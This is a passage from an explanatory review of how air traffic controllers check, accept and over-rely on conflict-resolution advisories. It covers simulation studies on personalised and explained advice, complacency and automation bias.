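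Later trials gave controllers ranked resolutions. BULATSA, the Bulgarian air traffic provider, tested a tool called TESLA with Airbus from 10 to 14 October 2022. According to SESAR Joint Undertaking's *SESAR Solution 53B SPR-INTEROP/OSED for V3* (2023), nine licensed controllers worked with traffic from the busiest day of 2019, increased by 10%. They could easily detect and resolve conflicts with the tool, but even resolutions they considered correct did not always fit their plans. Approach controllers found the resolutions less useful than en-route controllers did, and needed more help with the landing order. When several aircraft were involved, the display of conflicting trajectories was occasionally overwhelming.

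The report also recommends showing controllers how reliable each conflict prediction is. This would especially help with the first check. If the reliability rating is accurate, a controller could spend less time on well-supported predictions and examine doubtful ones more closely.

In a later simulation of Milan's airspace, held in Rome, ENAV and the manufacturer Leonardo offered controllers resolutions automatically and on request. SESAR Joint Undertaking reports from the first debriefings that such suggestions might help controllers avoid a "blind spot", in which they focus on resolving one conflict and miss another with a nearby aircraft. An advisory can thus serve as a check on the controller's own solution. These were first impressions, however. In *Advanced conflict detection and resolution concepts*, a presentation for Leonardo, Strano names the interface's usability as a weak point.

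### Learning where a tool goes wrong

Simulations lasting a few days show how controllers use a new tool. Procter and Rouncefield (2025), in *Trustworthy AI*, studied how controllers treat tools they know well by observing work in two British operations rooms and watching trainees in simulators. They also recorded discussions, averaging an hour, with 12 controllers and with instructors at a training college, and searched the transcripts for common themes. This kind of study, called ethnography, can reveal habits that people find too ordinary to mention in a questionnaire.

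One controller said that at least half of the potential conflicts shown by a tool were never conflicts, and that the skill lay in "weeding out the spurious conflict alerts". Another found a tool right about 90% of the time and had learned to be careful in situations where it had misled them before. Procter and Rouncefield conclude that controllers know "contours" of trust, meaning the situations in which a tool is more or less dependable, and adjust them with experience, rather than simply trusting or distrusting the tool.

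Controllers also learn from colleagues. British controllers work in watches (groups that share shifts) and exchange tips about what a tool is good for. Different watches use the same equipment in different ways. Two controllers might therefore check the same advisory differently, depending on what has gone wrong for them or their colleagues.

*Trust & Air Traffic Control* (Procter and Rouncefield, 2026), another paper on British operations rooms, describes what controllers do when they doubt a tool. They use their understanding of how it works, look out for unusual cases in which it is likely to be wrong, and compare its output with other tools' output. They are trained never to rely on tools alone when making a decision.

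Comparing tools helps most when they use different information. At Maastricht, a disagreement between VERA and the route-based alert may indicate that one of the aircraft is about to turn. But two tools that use the same flight data will give the same result even if a controller has forgotten to enter a climb clearance. She can catch the omission only by remembering the clearance or noticing on the radar that the aircraft has started to climb.

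These studies are good evidence that experienced controllers don't follow their tools blindly, but weaker evidence that controllers judge them correctly. The researchers did not count how often controllers dismissed real warnings. They argue mainly from the fact that British air traffic control is safe despite its imperfect tools, but that safety also depends on colleagues, procedures and the short-term alerts.

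Those tools detected conflicts but did not propose solutions. The weak spots of a tool that issues advisories may be harder to learn. A controller who ignores a false warning can watch the two aircraft pass far apart and learn that the tool was wrong. But if she accepts an advisory and the aircraft pass safely, she doesn't find out whether they would have done so without it, and if she rejects one, she doesn't see how it would have turned out.

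Procter and Rouncefield think software might one day recommend actions for a controller to accept or reject. They argue that controllers could judge these recommendations only if they could see how the software behaves. Controllers would also need to stay in practice, because a controller who rejects an advisory must solve the conflict without it. In Britain, controllers must already control traffic for at least 14 hours a month to keep their qualification.

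### After the controller accepts

Controllers who work by voice still have to instruct the pilot and listen to the readback after accepting an advisory on the screen. If the advisory is "turn left heading 350" and the pilot reads back 340, the controller has to notice the error, even though the ground system may already have the correct heading. With data link, a single click can send the clearance exactly as the software generated it. This prevents mishearing, but the controller no longer says the instruction aloud and so loses a chance to realise that it is wrong.

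Each of a sector's two controllers also has to know what the other is doing. In the Prague exercise, the planning controller and the executive controller could both change routes. They risked making opposite changes to resolve the same conflict, which might delay the solution or make the conflict worse. SESAR Joint Undertaking's report recommends a local procedure to prevent this, such as talking before either controller enters a change or marking the conflict as being resolved. If the new route affects the next sector, the controller there should see it too.

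Once the pilot has the instruction, the controller monitors whether the aircraft follows it. At Maastricht, the data label warns her if the crew has selected the wrong level, if the aircraft is not climbing or descending as instructed, or if it is leaving its cleared route. She can also keep the pair on VERA's list and watch how the predicted minimum distance changes. SESAR Joint Undertaking's *Final Project Report* (2015) reports that warnings about such deviations, together with reminders of instructions still to be given, had a positive effect on safety in simulations.

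These warnings compare the aircraft with its clearance but don't show whether the clearance was a good one. If B turns 10 degrees as instructed but a stronger wind than forecast reduces the gap, the controller still has to act. She might turn B further, turn A as well, or use a different level if one is free. Every correction needs the same checks as the original advisory, with less time to make them. When the aircraft are clear of each other, she sends B back to its route, which completes the resolution.

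### Informed consent or a reflex click

A controller gives informed consent if she has checked the advisory well enough to have a reason for accepting it. She would have rejected it if she had found a problem, such as a third aircraft in the way. With a reflex click, she accepts the advisory without this check, perhaps because the tool has been right all morning. When the advisory is sound, both lead to the same clearance and safe outcome.

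SESAR Joint Undertaking's 2019 report warns that controllers who rely too much on a tool may stop cross-checking it, which would be worse when bad weather makes the predictions less accurate. Controllers may also feel that repeating a task the system has already done is a waste of time. These are risks that experts identified before and during the exercises, not results. The report also notes that controllers would need more exposure to the new functions, and considerable trust in them, before complacency could appear in a test.

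In the Bulgarian trial, observers saw controllers continue to scan for conflicts and consider other resolutions, much as they would in daily work. This is encouraging, but the nine controllers were new to the tool and knew they were being watched. The trial is weak evidence of how they would behave after a year of good advisories.

A system log can show when an advisory appeared, when the controller pressed the button, and whether she changed anything first. If the designers chose to record it, the log can also show whether she opened a what-if probe or selected a pair of aircraft in VERA, but not whether she looked at the result or understood it. She may also have checked thoroughly by looking at the radar, which leaves no log entry.

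The time a controller takes to accept an advisory does not reliably show how carefully she checked it. A controller who accepts after two seconds may not have read the advisory properly, or may have been about to give the same instruction herself. If she takes 20 seconds, she may have examined every nearby aircraft or spent 18 of those seconds talking to another pilot. Radio recordings can be used to distinguish some of these cases.

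De Rooij and colleagues planned to combine logs of tool use with eye tracking to estimate which path through their flowcharts a controller takes. If eye tracking showed that she never looked at an aircraft that the advisory would turn another aircraft towards, that would be strong evidence against a proper check. If she did look, eye tracking would still not show what she concluded. The best evidence comes from advisories with errors she could have found, because only in those cases would a controller who checks act differently from one who clicks by reflex.

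## Do controllers accept advisories more readily when these match their own solutions or are explained?

Controllers also reject error-free advisories. An advisory may turn an aircraft the controller meant to leave alone, or keep two aircraft further apart than she thinks necessary, and she may not see why the software chose it. Westin (2017) reports in his Delft University of Technology doctoral thesis, *Strategic Conformance*, that several earlier resolution tools failed because controllers would not accept them. He thinks they refused partly because the software solved conflicts differently from people.

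Researchers have tried two ways of getting controllers to accept advisories more readily. One is to increase strategic conformance, Westin's term for the match between the machine's solution and the way the controller would have solved the same conflict. The other is to increase transparency, or how much the display shows about what an advisory is meant to achieve and why the software chose it. Each might partly replace the other, since a controller who sees her own solution on the screen hardly needs an explanation of it.

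### Their own solutions in disguise

Writing software that solves conflicts exactly as a particular controller does is difficult. EUROCONTROL's CORA project had tried to build a tool around the solutions controllers usually choose, but could not guarantee that it would show a given controller her own solution. Instead of using resolution software, the European project MUFASA recorded controllers solving conflicts by hand and later showed them the recordings as machine advice.

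Sixteen controllers from the Shannon centre in Ireland took part, with an average of two and a half years of experience. Twelve worked en-route traffic, three were about to finish their en-route training, and one worked in the tower. In the first week, each controller worked through sixteen two-minute exercises, each with one planned conflict. The team had created these from four traffic situations by rotating them and renaming the waypoints. In the fourth week, the controllers repeated the exercises with a supposed automatic aid.

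Half of the advisories repeated the controller's own solution. The rest repeated a colleague's solution that moved the other aircraft or used a different type or direction of manoeuvre. All of the advisories resolved the conflict. The team told the controllers this, and also that a better solution might exist. Controllers had 15 seconds to accept or reject each advisory. Afterwards they said they had not recognised their own solutions.

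| | Own solution | Colleague's solution |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 75.0% | 56.6% |
| Average response time | 4.9 seconds | 5.9 seconds |
| Response time when accepting | 4.4 seconds | 5.0 seconds |
| Response time when rejecting | 6.0 seconds | 7.2 seconds |
| Agreement, in standard deviations from the average | +0.23 | −0.23 |

Controllers accepted their own solutions more often, agreed with them more and responded to them faster, as *Mismatches Between Automation and Human Strategies* (Westin, Borst and Hilburn, 2013) also reported. All three differences were statistically significant. The extra second of response time matters a little more than it seems because the simulator ran at four times normal speed.

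The amount of traffic affected acceptance about as much as whether the advisory matched the controller's own solution. Controllers accepted 74.6% of advisories in the busy exercises and 57.0% in the quiet ones, although the advisories were no better in the busy ones. Westin suspects that controllers under time pressure did not fully evaluate the advisories. Higher acceptance can therefore mean that the advice suits controllers better, or only that they are checking it less.

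The experiment is good evidence that controllers prefer their own solutions to a colleague's. It is weaker evidence of how they would react to software, because every advisory was a solution that a working controller had used. None was as odd as the tiny turn and speed change that the force-field method produced in the earlier example. All aircraft also flew at one level, so controllers couldn't resolve conflicts by changing an aircraft's altitude, as they often do in daily work.

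### Why controllers refused their own solutions

Controllers rejected 64 of the 256 advisories that repeated their own solutions, or 25%. TU Delft's *MUFASA 2*, a web page about the follow-up project, gives 61, or 23.8%. Controllers may reject their own solutions because they solve the same conflict differently from one week to the next, distrust advice from a machine, or do not understand from the display what an advisory is meant to achieve.

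In *An Empirical Investigation Into Three Underlying Factors Affecting Automation Acceptance*, Westin, Borst and Hilburn tested these explanations with fourteen Swedish participants, five experienced controllers and nine trainees. They all first solved one conflict four times without advice, again in disguised versions. In this conflict, two aircraft at the same level and speed approached each other at right angles and would have collided in the middle of the sector.

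Whether a controller counts as consistent depends on which part of the solution one compares. Seven of the fourteen consistently turned one of the aircraft right, but only three of them turned the same aircraft right each time. Four moved both aircraft. If one compares only where controllers sent the first aircraft they moved, seven consistently sent it behind the other, four consistently sent it in front, and three did each twice.

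Controllers therefore seem to have a general plan for solving a conflict but not to settle on the same details each time. Westin concluded the same after analysing the manual solutions from all his experiments. Individual controllers were fairly consistent about whether one aircraft should pass in front of or behind the other, but less consistent about the direction and size of the turn. They also disagreed with one another, so a tool that suits one controller may not suit another.

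The evidence for consistency is weaker than it first appears. Every participant solved the conflict the same way at least three times out of four, by at least one of four definitions of "the same way". But if a controller chose between in front and behind by coin toss, 10 of the 16 possible sequences would pass that test on a single definition, and having four definitions gives more chances to pass. Ten of the fourteen participants did the same thing all four times, which is better evidence because only 2 of the 16 sequences would pass that stricter test on a single definition.

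Asking controllers what they prefer may not help much either. Seven of them consistently solved the conflict by sending aircraft A behind aircraft B. When the researchers asked afterwards, nobody said they would do this, and four said they would send B behind A.

Some of the rejected advisories may not have been the controllers' own solutions. In the follow-up paper, Westin and colleagues mention that MUFASA used a mixture of exact copies and averages of a controller's several attempts, and an average can be a solution the controller never gave. Inconsistent controllers and imprecise copies together could explain many of the rejections without any bias against machines.

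The team tested for such a bias by telling the five experienced controllers in one session that the advice came from another controller, and in the other that it came from automation. Both sessions used the same kind of advice. The controllers accepted 19 of 20 advisories, so acceptance barely differed between the two sources. In the questionnaires, they slightly preferred the human source and thought its solutions were safer and more like their own. Two of the five said they had accepted advisories they disagreed with. One wrote that they "had no reason to distrust them", which was reasonable because every advisory was safe.

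The nine trainees tested two versions of a display called the solution space diagram. When a controller selects an aircraft, the diagram draws a ring around it and colours the headings that would lead to a conflict. The simpler version does this only for the aircraft's current speed. The fuller version covers every speed the aircraft can fly, so the coloured areas become triangles, and the controller can tell from their shape where the other aircraft is.

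The trainees said that the triangles helped them understand why the system had suggested a solution, but also found them more cluttered. They accepted 13 of 18 advisories with each version, so this better understanding had no measurable effect on acceptance. They accepted 14 of 18 advisories in their own style and 12 of 18 in somebody else's, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

There may be two reasons for this. The triangles explain the traffic around an aircraft but not why the software chose one solution over another. The researchers had also recorded the trainees' "own" solutions with the simpler display, and trainees tended to use more speed changes with the triangles, so some of the recorded solutions may no longer have been what they would have chosen. If so, changing the display could make a model of a controller's preferences out of date.

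### Software that learns a controller's habits

Replays work in an experiment but not in daily traffic, because no conflict recurs in exactly the same form. A real tool would have to predict what the controller would do in a new situation. It could learn from a group of controllers, which provides more data, or from one controller, which should give a closer match.

Westin, Borst and colleagues describe two earlier studies in *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution*. Regtuit and colleagues used reinforcement learning to reproduce solutions that controllers regard as good practice. Van Rooijen and colleagues trained a separate neural network for each of twelve people, using images of the solution space diagram. These personal networks predicted people's solutions significantly better than networks trained on everyone's data, and worked best for people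 who solved conflicts consistently. However, none of the twelve had experience controlling traffic.

The MAHALO project then tested personalised advice with working controllers while varying the amount of explanation. *Transparent and Personalised AI Support in Air Traffic Control* presents the idea in a four-cell table. An AI that does something strange is "stupid" if the controller sees no reason for it, but only "peculiar" if the controller understands the reason. An AI that does the right thing is "confusing" without a reason and "perfect" with one.

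In the table, the controller's own solution counts as the right one. That is convenient for studying acceptance, but controllers make mistakes too. A tool that copied a controller's mistake and explained it clearly would also belong in the "perfect" cell.

### MAHALO's three kinds of advice

Thirty-four controllers took part in Italy and Sweden. The team discarded faulty data from two, leaving 18 in Italy and 14 in Sweden. *Learning for Air Traffic Management*, a later paper from the project, reports 35 participants. The controllers averaged 21 years of experience in Italy and almost 17 in Sweden, far more than those at Shannon.

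Each controller first solved 36 conflicts by hand, made up of six situations repeated six times. The researchers used these solutions to prepare two of the three kinds of advice. They had planned to train a personal model for each controller, but there was too little data for the models to learn reliably, so they based the personal advice on patterns in each controller's six solutions to a conflict. The group advice came from a neural network trained on many controllers' solutions.

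The third kind was not based on controllers' preferences. A reinforcement learning program adjusted the settings of Modified Voltage Potential, the force-field method described earlier, to avoid losses of separation and keep detours short. Westin and colleagues call the result "optimal", but it was optimal only among the options, and by the measures, that they gave the program.

Each kind of advice appeared at three levels of explanation. The lowest level showed only a line in the direction of the proposed heading. The middle level added the solution space diagram. The highest also added text explaining the solution and giving its target distance at the closest point of approach.

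Four to six weeks after the first session, the controllers supervised a program that handled routine tasks and proposed a heading whenever it found a conflict. The aircraft were on tracks 68 degrees apart in one conflict and 134 degrees apart in the other. Each controller did 18 runs, one for each combination of three kinds of advice, three levels of explanation and the two conflicts. Controllers could accept the advisory, alter the heading slightly, turn the aircraft the other way or change its level instead. In Sweden they could also reject the advisory and move the other aircraft, but the Italian version had no reject button.

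### Results that changed direction

If personal advice is generally better, it should have done well in both countries and both conflicts. The table shows where the controllers' agreement ratings differed significantly and how much the controllers changed the planned distance between the aircraft.

| Site and conflict | Agreement | Average change to the planned distance |
|---|---|---|
| Italy, 68 degrees | Optimised higher than personal and group | Optimised 0.5 miles, group 1.5, personal 1.6 |
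| Italy, 134 degrees | No overall difference between the three | No significant difference |
| Sweden, 68 degrees | Personal and optimised higher than group | Personal 0.7 miles, group 1.5, optimised 2.0 |
| Sweden, 134 degrees | Personal and group higher than optimised | Largest for optimised |

Personal advice did not score significantly higher than both alternatives in any of the four cases. In the first Italian conflict, it scored lower than the advice that ignored controllers' preferences. In Sweden, it shared first place with the optimised advice in one conflict and with the group advice in the other. Response times differed significantly only in the Swedish 68-degree conflict, where controllers responded faster to personal than to group advice.

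The optimised advice was very different in the two countries, which probably explains much of this. An early, small turn, as in Italy, is easier to agree with than a late one that keeps the aircraft twice the required distance apart, as in Sweden. In Italy the advice appeared 20 seconds into the exercise and was a turn of around 15 degrees. The target separation was 6.6 miles in one conflict and 7.7 in the other. In Sweden the target was more than 10 miles, and the advice appeared only after about a minute and a half, later than most of the personal advice.

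The group advice also differed. The Italian model was trained on 720 Italian solutions, and the Swedish model on the same 720 plus 576 from Sweden. More than half of the solutions behind the Swedish controllers' group advice were therefore Italian. This may be why they disliked the advice in one conflict, but it doesn't explain why they liked it in the other.

Westin and colleagues found a more useful pattern in the distances controllers left between aircraft when working by hand. They split the controllers at each site into two halves: those who usually left a distance close to the target of the optimised advice, and those who preferred a distance further from it. In the Italian 134-degree conflict with full explanation, the median change to the advised distance was zero in the first half and 2.6 miles in the second. In the same conflict in Sweden, the median changes were 1.1 and 3.2 miles.

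The half of the controllers whose preferences were closer to the advice also tended to rate it as easier to understand and more like their own solution. The one clear exception was the Italian 68-degree conflict without explanation, where the controllers whose preferences were further from the advice agreed with it more.

This is the most plausible explanation of the results, but it needs a separate test because the team decided to compare the two halves after noticing that controllers' distances fell into two clusters. Seven measures, three levels of explanation and four cases allow 84 comparisons. Eleven were significant, and about four would be by chance. But ten of the eleven pointed in the expected direction, which would rarely happen by chance.

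### When an explanation lowers agreement

The amount of explanation had no significant overall effect on any measure. Any tendency was for controllers to respond less favourably when they had more information. In the Italian 134-degree conflict, more explanation raised agreement with the group advice but lowered agreement with the personal and optimised advice.

Westin and colleagues expected explanations to help, and they give a convincing account of why the explanations didn't. Suppose a controller normally leaves 9 miles between crossing aircraft, and the software proposes a turn that leaves 6.6. If the display shows only a line, the turn may look fine to her. If a text gives the target as 6.6 miles, she notices the difference and turns the aircraft another 5 degrees. She agrees with the software less because she now has information she wanted.

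The explanations were also limited. They mainly showed how far apart the aircraft would pass, and did not compare the proposed solution with the one the controller would have chosen. Westin and colleagues suggest that future systems should make this comparison. For example, a controller who wants to turn the other aircraft could then learn that this would lead it towards a third one. These explanations did not raise acceptance in MAHALO, but the results don't rule out that better ones would.

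### Does personalisation help?

Westin and colleagues conclude that "personalization helps in making an AI-based advisory system more acceptable". Results from MUFASA support this for solutions that controllers had produced themselves. Results from MAHALO support it in Sweden but not in Italy, where personalized advice never ranked first.

One defence of the conclusion is that MAHALO's personal advice was not personal enough. Six solutions to a conflict are few, and most controllers varied which aircraft they moved, which way they turned it and how much distance they left, so the advice may have been based on habits they did not have. But a real tool would have the same problem, and would also need to predict solutions to new conflicts. If specialists could not find a stable preference in six nearly identical conflicts, it will be no easier to find one in everyday traffic, although a tool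 in service would collect far more data.

The missing reject button makes the Italian results harder to interpret. Controllers could accept or change the advisory, but they could not choose to move the other aircraft instead. The choice of aircraft is a large part of a controller's solution, so the Italian version could not fully measure whether the advice matched the controller's own. However, the agreement ratings don't depend on the button, and they also favoured the optimised advice in one conflict.

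Two conflicts are also a narrow basis for conclusions. By the end, each controller had seen both fifteen times, including six in the first session. The kinds of advice differed in timing as well as solution, so a controller may have disliked an advisory simply because it came late.

The results better support the narrower claim that controllers change an advisory less when it leaves about the distance between aircraft that they would have left. A tool could achieve this with a single setting, without a model of each controller's habits. Westin and colleagues propose letting controllers adjust such settings within limits. A controller could choose 7 or 9 miles, for instance, while the software still decides which aircraft to turn. Such a setting would be easier to build and explain than a neural network for each person, and easier to correct when a controller changes her mind.

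Advice tailored to each controller can also cause problems for coworkers. Westin and colleagues point out in the follow-up to MUFASA that a controller who takes over a sector has to understand what the previous one was doing and why. This is easier if everyone gets similar advice. The planning and executive controllers who share a sector might also see different solutions to the same conflict, which would add to the risk of opposite changes seen in the Prague exercise.

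### What controllers asked for in Madrid

The Spanish-led project TAPAS studied when controllers need explanations. In *Transparency & Explainability in higher levels of automation in the ATM domain*, Valle, Lema and colleagues describe a three-day simulation in which Spanish controllers worked two high-altitude sectors of the Madrid centre with recorded traffic from 2019. The software used reinforcement learning to propose turns, level changes, speed changes and direct routes, and it updated its solutions every 30 seconds.

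The designers deliberately left out a component that would explain how the software reached its decisions. The display listed the aircraft in conflict, the time and distance at their closest point of approach, and how serious the conflict was. It also ranked the clearances that might resolve it. They thought controllers would understand the advice from these facts and would have no time to read much more.

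The controllers largely agreed that they mainly needed the two callsigns, the time to the conflict, the predicted distance, the best solution, and the point at which the aircraft should return to its route. They preferred to see one solution, with others available if they wanted them. A map of the conflict was of little use because the radar already showed the same thing. When they disagreed with a proposed clearance, they still tended to accept it if it solved the conflict.

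Some of the controllers' requests were about the advice itself. They wanted the software to stay within each aircraft's limits, such as its maximum altitude, and to descend aircraft that were about to descend anyway. Explaining a climb would not make it acceptable if the aircraft could not reach the level. The software had been trained on traffic controlled from Barcelona, so it may not have learned everything that matters in Madrid.

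TAPAS also tested a different tool with flow managers, who plan a day ahead and have more time to read. That tool did explain how it reached its decisions. The flow managers found the explanations suitable but sometimes obscure, and thought the step-by-step detail would be more useful in training and certification than in daily work. They pointed out that an algorithm already assigns delays to flights without showing how it works, and that they trust it because it solves the problem.

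Valle and colleagues conclude from both exercises that people want reliable solutions and a chance to see a solution's effect before they decide, more than they want explanations. This fits MAHALO, where extra information did not make controllers accept more advisories. But the evidence consists of questionnaires, discussions and observation, and the paper does not give the number of controllers. The team also did not compare the same advisories with and without explanation. The simulation shows what controllers thought they needed, which may differ from what would have helped them find an error.

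### Accepting good advice and rejecting bad advice

These experiments mostly treat higher acceptance as a success, which makes sense if every advisory is sound. But in real use some advisories will be wrong, perhaps because of an outdated wind forecast or a clearance that nobody entered into the system. A good explanation should make controllers more likely to reject those advisories.

The overall acceptance rate can mislead. Suppose a tool gives 100 advisories, 90 sound and 10 faulty, and its designers can choose between two kinds of explanation. The first is persuasive and makes every advisory look better, including the faulty ones, while the second gives controllers something they can check.

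| Display | Sound advisories accepted | Faulty advisories accepted | Total accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 63 of 90 | 7 of 10 | 70% |
| Persuasive explanation | 81 of 90 | 9 of 10 | 90% |
| Explanation that can be checked | 72 of 90 | 2 of 10 | 74% |

If a study reported only total acceptance, the persuasive explanation would look better, even though controllers accept faulty advisories most often when given it. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers have to include some faulty advisories and count how often controllers reject them. MUFASA and its follow-ups used only solutions that worked, and Westin and colleagues describe no deliberately faulty advice in MAHALO. TAPAS included malfunctions in runs where the software carried out its own solutions, and the controllers noticed all of them and took over. Valle and colleagues had expected this from well-trained controllers,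 and the result doesn't show whether the display helped.

Some evidence comes from Helldin's experiments in other fields, which Westin summarises. Drivers who were shown how well an automated car could handle the current situation took over faster and more appropriately when the car reached its limits. Air defence operators who saw how uncertain the system was about each target became more cautious in identifying targets. Both displays showed people when to doubt the machine, which is more useful to a controller than a general argument for its solution. However, Helldin found that more information can increase workload and slow decisions, which is a serious problem when a conflict is minutes away.

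An advisory's explanation could give the facts on which the solution depends, so that the controller can check them. She can't do this with a message that only describes the proposed route as "safe and efficient". In the AWARE example, the tool rejected most manoeuvres because of a third aircraft. If the display showed this reason, the controller could find that aircraft on the radar and check that it was still at the same level. If it had just left that level, she would know that the software was using outdated data and could look for a better solution.

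Matching a controller's own solutions does not help her catch her own mistakes. If she habitually overlooks aircraft climbing from below, a tool that has learned from her will tend to propose turns that overlook them too, unless a separate test catches the problem. She will probably find the advice convincing because it is what she would have done, so the tool no longer gives her much of a second opinion, which was one of the benefits that controllers saw in the tool tested on Milan's airspace.

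Westin recognises this danger, warning that personalised systems can influence acceptance and trust regardless of how well they perform, and he regards this as an ethical problem for their designers. He also thinks that matching may be most useful when a tool is new to controllers. In the follow-up paper, Westin and colleagues suggest that a new tool could begin by imitating each controller's solutions and then gradually propose better ones as trust grows. This might help controllers accept a good tool in its first months. But they would learn to trust the tool while its advice matched their own solutions, and the advice would begin to differ just when they had become used to accepting it.

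## When do controllers rely on advisories too much or too little?

A controller who is used to good advisories will eventually get a wrong one. She relies on the tool too much if she accepts an unsafe advisory that she could have caught, or misses a conflict because the tool didn't show it. She relies on it too little if she ignores sound warnings and solutions. The right amount of reliance depends on the situation. A quick glance at the advisory may be enough for a routine level change in calm weather, but not when storms have put half the traffic on headings.

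### How good advice weakens the check

Most definitions of complacency require both reduced monitoring and a resulting drop in performance, according to *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, which presents a complacency questionnaire. Complacency therefore becomes visible only when something goes wrong, so it is hard to measure in a control room where the tool is almost always right.

Complacency is understandable because a controller has limited attention and many aircraft to watch. If she checks hundreds of advisories and finds nothing wrong, the checks seem useless, so she uses the time for other work. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* adds that people cannot stay fully attentive for hours while waiting for rare events. People who work with extremely reliable systems also tend to underestimate the chance of an error.

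Automation bias means letting the machine's advice replace one's own assessment. In *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, Wickens, Clegg and colleagues link automation bias to incorrect advice and complacency to missing advice. They study both when the tool first fails after a long run of correct results.

In the earlier example of two airliners on crossing tracks, suppose the software proposes turning B left towards a third aircraft. A controller with automation bias accepts the advisory because she hasn't looked for other traffic herself. If the software instead fails to detect the conflict between A and B, a complacent controller misses it too, because she has stopped looking for conflicts that the software doesn't show. Checking advisories carefully wouldn't help her, because the software gives no advisory for a conflict it hasn't detected.

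A controller can also lose "the picture", her mental model of where the aircraft are, what they will do next and what she plans to do with them. She builds it by scanning the traffic and solving conflicts. If software does much of this work, she has less reason to build it. When the software fails, she may notice at once but still need time to understand the traffic before she can act.

### What happens when the aid is wrong

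*Automation in Future Air Traffic Management* (Metzger and Parasuraman, 2005) reports experiments in which experienced, fully qualified controllers worked with and without a decision aid for aircraft conflicts. The experiments simulated Free Flight, a concept in which pilots share responsibility for decisions that controllers normally make. In the first experiment, the aid was reliable, and controllers performed better and reported less mental workload with it. In the second, the aid was inaccurate, and controllers detected one particular conflict better without it.

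Controllers sometimes miss conflicts without any aid, so a missed conflict doesn't by itself show over-reliance. Here, though, the aid made controllers perform worse than they did manually. One conflict is a narrow basis for estimating how much worse. Free Flight also gives controllers a less active role than they have today, which probably makes it easier to lose track of the traffic.

Later experiments with simpler tasks found the same pattern. *Automated decision aids*, a 2023 study by Strickland, Heathcote and colleagues, compared people's performance on a conflict detection task with and without an aid. With the aid, people were more accurate when it was right and made more errors when it was wrong. They took longer to correctly overrule the aid than to give similar answers without it. An aid that was right only 75% of the time influenced their choices less, so people adjust to a tool's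 reliability to some extent.

In *Inhibitory Cognitive Control Allows Automated Advice to Improve Accuracy While Minimizing Misuse*, 24 participants each made 2,400 decisions about whether aircraft would come into conflict, either alone or with an aid that was right 90% of the time. The paper proposes that advice makes people hold back the opposite answer. They still look at the aircraft, but they need more evidence to disagree with the advice. If controllers behave the same way, a busy controller might accept a faulty advisory before finishing the check that would have revealed the error.

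In *Transparency and Conflict Resolution Automation Reliability in Air Traffic Control*, Trapsilawati, Wickens and colleagues (2017) tested a conflict resolution tool and a display of the traffic's vertical situation with novices and professional controllers. Both aids improved performance and situation awareness in lighter and heavier traffic, even when the resolution tool was imperfect. Heavier traffic leaves less time for each decision, so this is some evidence that an imperfect tool can still help under time pressure.

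This result is consistent with Metzger and Parasuraman's, because an aid can improve performance on average and still worsen it when the aid is wrong. Suppose, with invented numbers, that controllers handle 90% of conflicts correctly by hand. With a tool, they handle 98% correctly when it is right but only 60% when it is wrong. If the tool is right nine times out of ten, they handle 94.2% correctly overall, which is better than by hand. The tool lowers average performance only if it is right less than about 79% of the time. But this average weights all errors equally, and the errors the tool adds may be more dangerous than those it prevents.

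Recent evidence suggests that how much the software does also matters. In *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*, Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2025) tested 204 students in a simulated sector. For half the students, the software resolved conflicts itself by having one of the aircraft climb 1,000 feet. For the other half, it only highlighted pairs of aircraft at the same level on converging paths, and the students had to judge which pairs were in conflict and act. The software failed on the same 6 of 30 conflicts in both groups.

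Students whose software normally resolved conflicts took 12.1 seconds longer than the comparison group to resolve conflicts that the software missed. An airliner at 480 knots flies 1.6 nautical miles in that time. The two groups did not differ significantly in how many of these conflicts they resolved, so the clearer effect was delay.

In earlier work by Griffiths and others, students reacted more slowly to a failure after their trust had risen above their own average. The 2025 study did not replicate this. Across both groups, students with raised trust resolved more of the missed conflicts, while those who felt busier or more tired than usual resolved fewer. A supervisor therefore couldn't identify over-reliance just by asking controllers how much they trust the tool, since high trust may simply mean that they have learned what it does well.

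The students were not controllers, and their software failed on one conflict in five. People who see failures that often have good reason to stay alert, so the experiment may underestimate complacency with a tool that rarely fails. Short experiments may also underestimate it. In *Mapping the Human Performance Envelope Through Multivariate Information Transfer*, published in 2026, participants worked with high automation for eight minutes, ordinary tools for eight, and malfunctioning high automation for the last eight. That is long enough to study sudden failure but, as in the Bulgarian trial, probably too short for complacency to develop.

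### Does it matter who finds the conflict?

Controllers might resolve a conflict less well when software finds it for them, if finding it themselves helps them understand it. NASA tested this in May 2015 with eight retired American controllers, who averaged 24.9 years of experience. Each worked alone in a simulated high-altitude sector, with up to 18 aircraft at once in normal traffic and up to 22 in heavier traffic.

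In one condition, participants searched for conflicts themselves and pressed keys when they found one. In the other, the radar display showed no aircraft until the software detected a conflict. Then all the traffic appeared, with the two conflicting aircraft highlighted. Once the conflict was resolved, the display went blank again. NASA used this artificial setup to separate detection from resolution and never intended it as a control room design.

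*Impact of Automation Support on the Conflict Resolution Task* (Mercer, Gomez and colleagues) combined the 20- and 60-minute runs. Controllers gave a clearance within 30 seconds of detection in 59% of cases when they had found the conflict themselves, but in only 49% when the software had found it. The gap was wider in heavier traffic (64% against 51%). *How Important is Conflict Detection to the Conflict Resolution Task?* (Mercer, Gabets and colleagues) then analyzed only the 60-minute runs and found that most of the difference disappeared.

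| Measure | Software detects | Controller detects |
|---|---|---|
| Clearance within 30 seconds, all runs | 49% | 59% |
| Clearance within 30 seconds, 60-minute runs | 51% | 53% |
| Average time to clearance, 60-minute runs | 44.9 seconds | 68.1 seconds |
| Questions about the traffic answered correctly, 60-minute runs | 72% | 76% |
| Average time to a correct answer, 60-minute runs | 7.1 seconds | 6.1 seconds |

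Of the three measures in the lower rows, only the time to a correct answer differed significantly between conditions. Controllers knew about as much about the traffic in both, but took a second longer to answer when the software had detected the conflicts. Mercer and colleagues consider this a small loss. On average, controllers gave clearances sooner when the software had found the conflict, but that difference could be due to chance.

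The timing was also imperfect. Controllers may not have pressed the keys as soon as they noticed a conflict, which would make their own response times look shorter. Aircraft labels could overlap when traffic appeared on the blank display, and controllers might have had to move them to read them.

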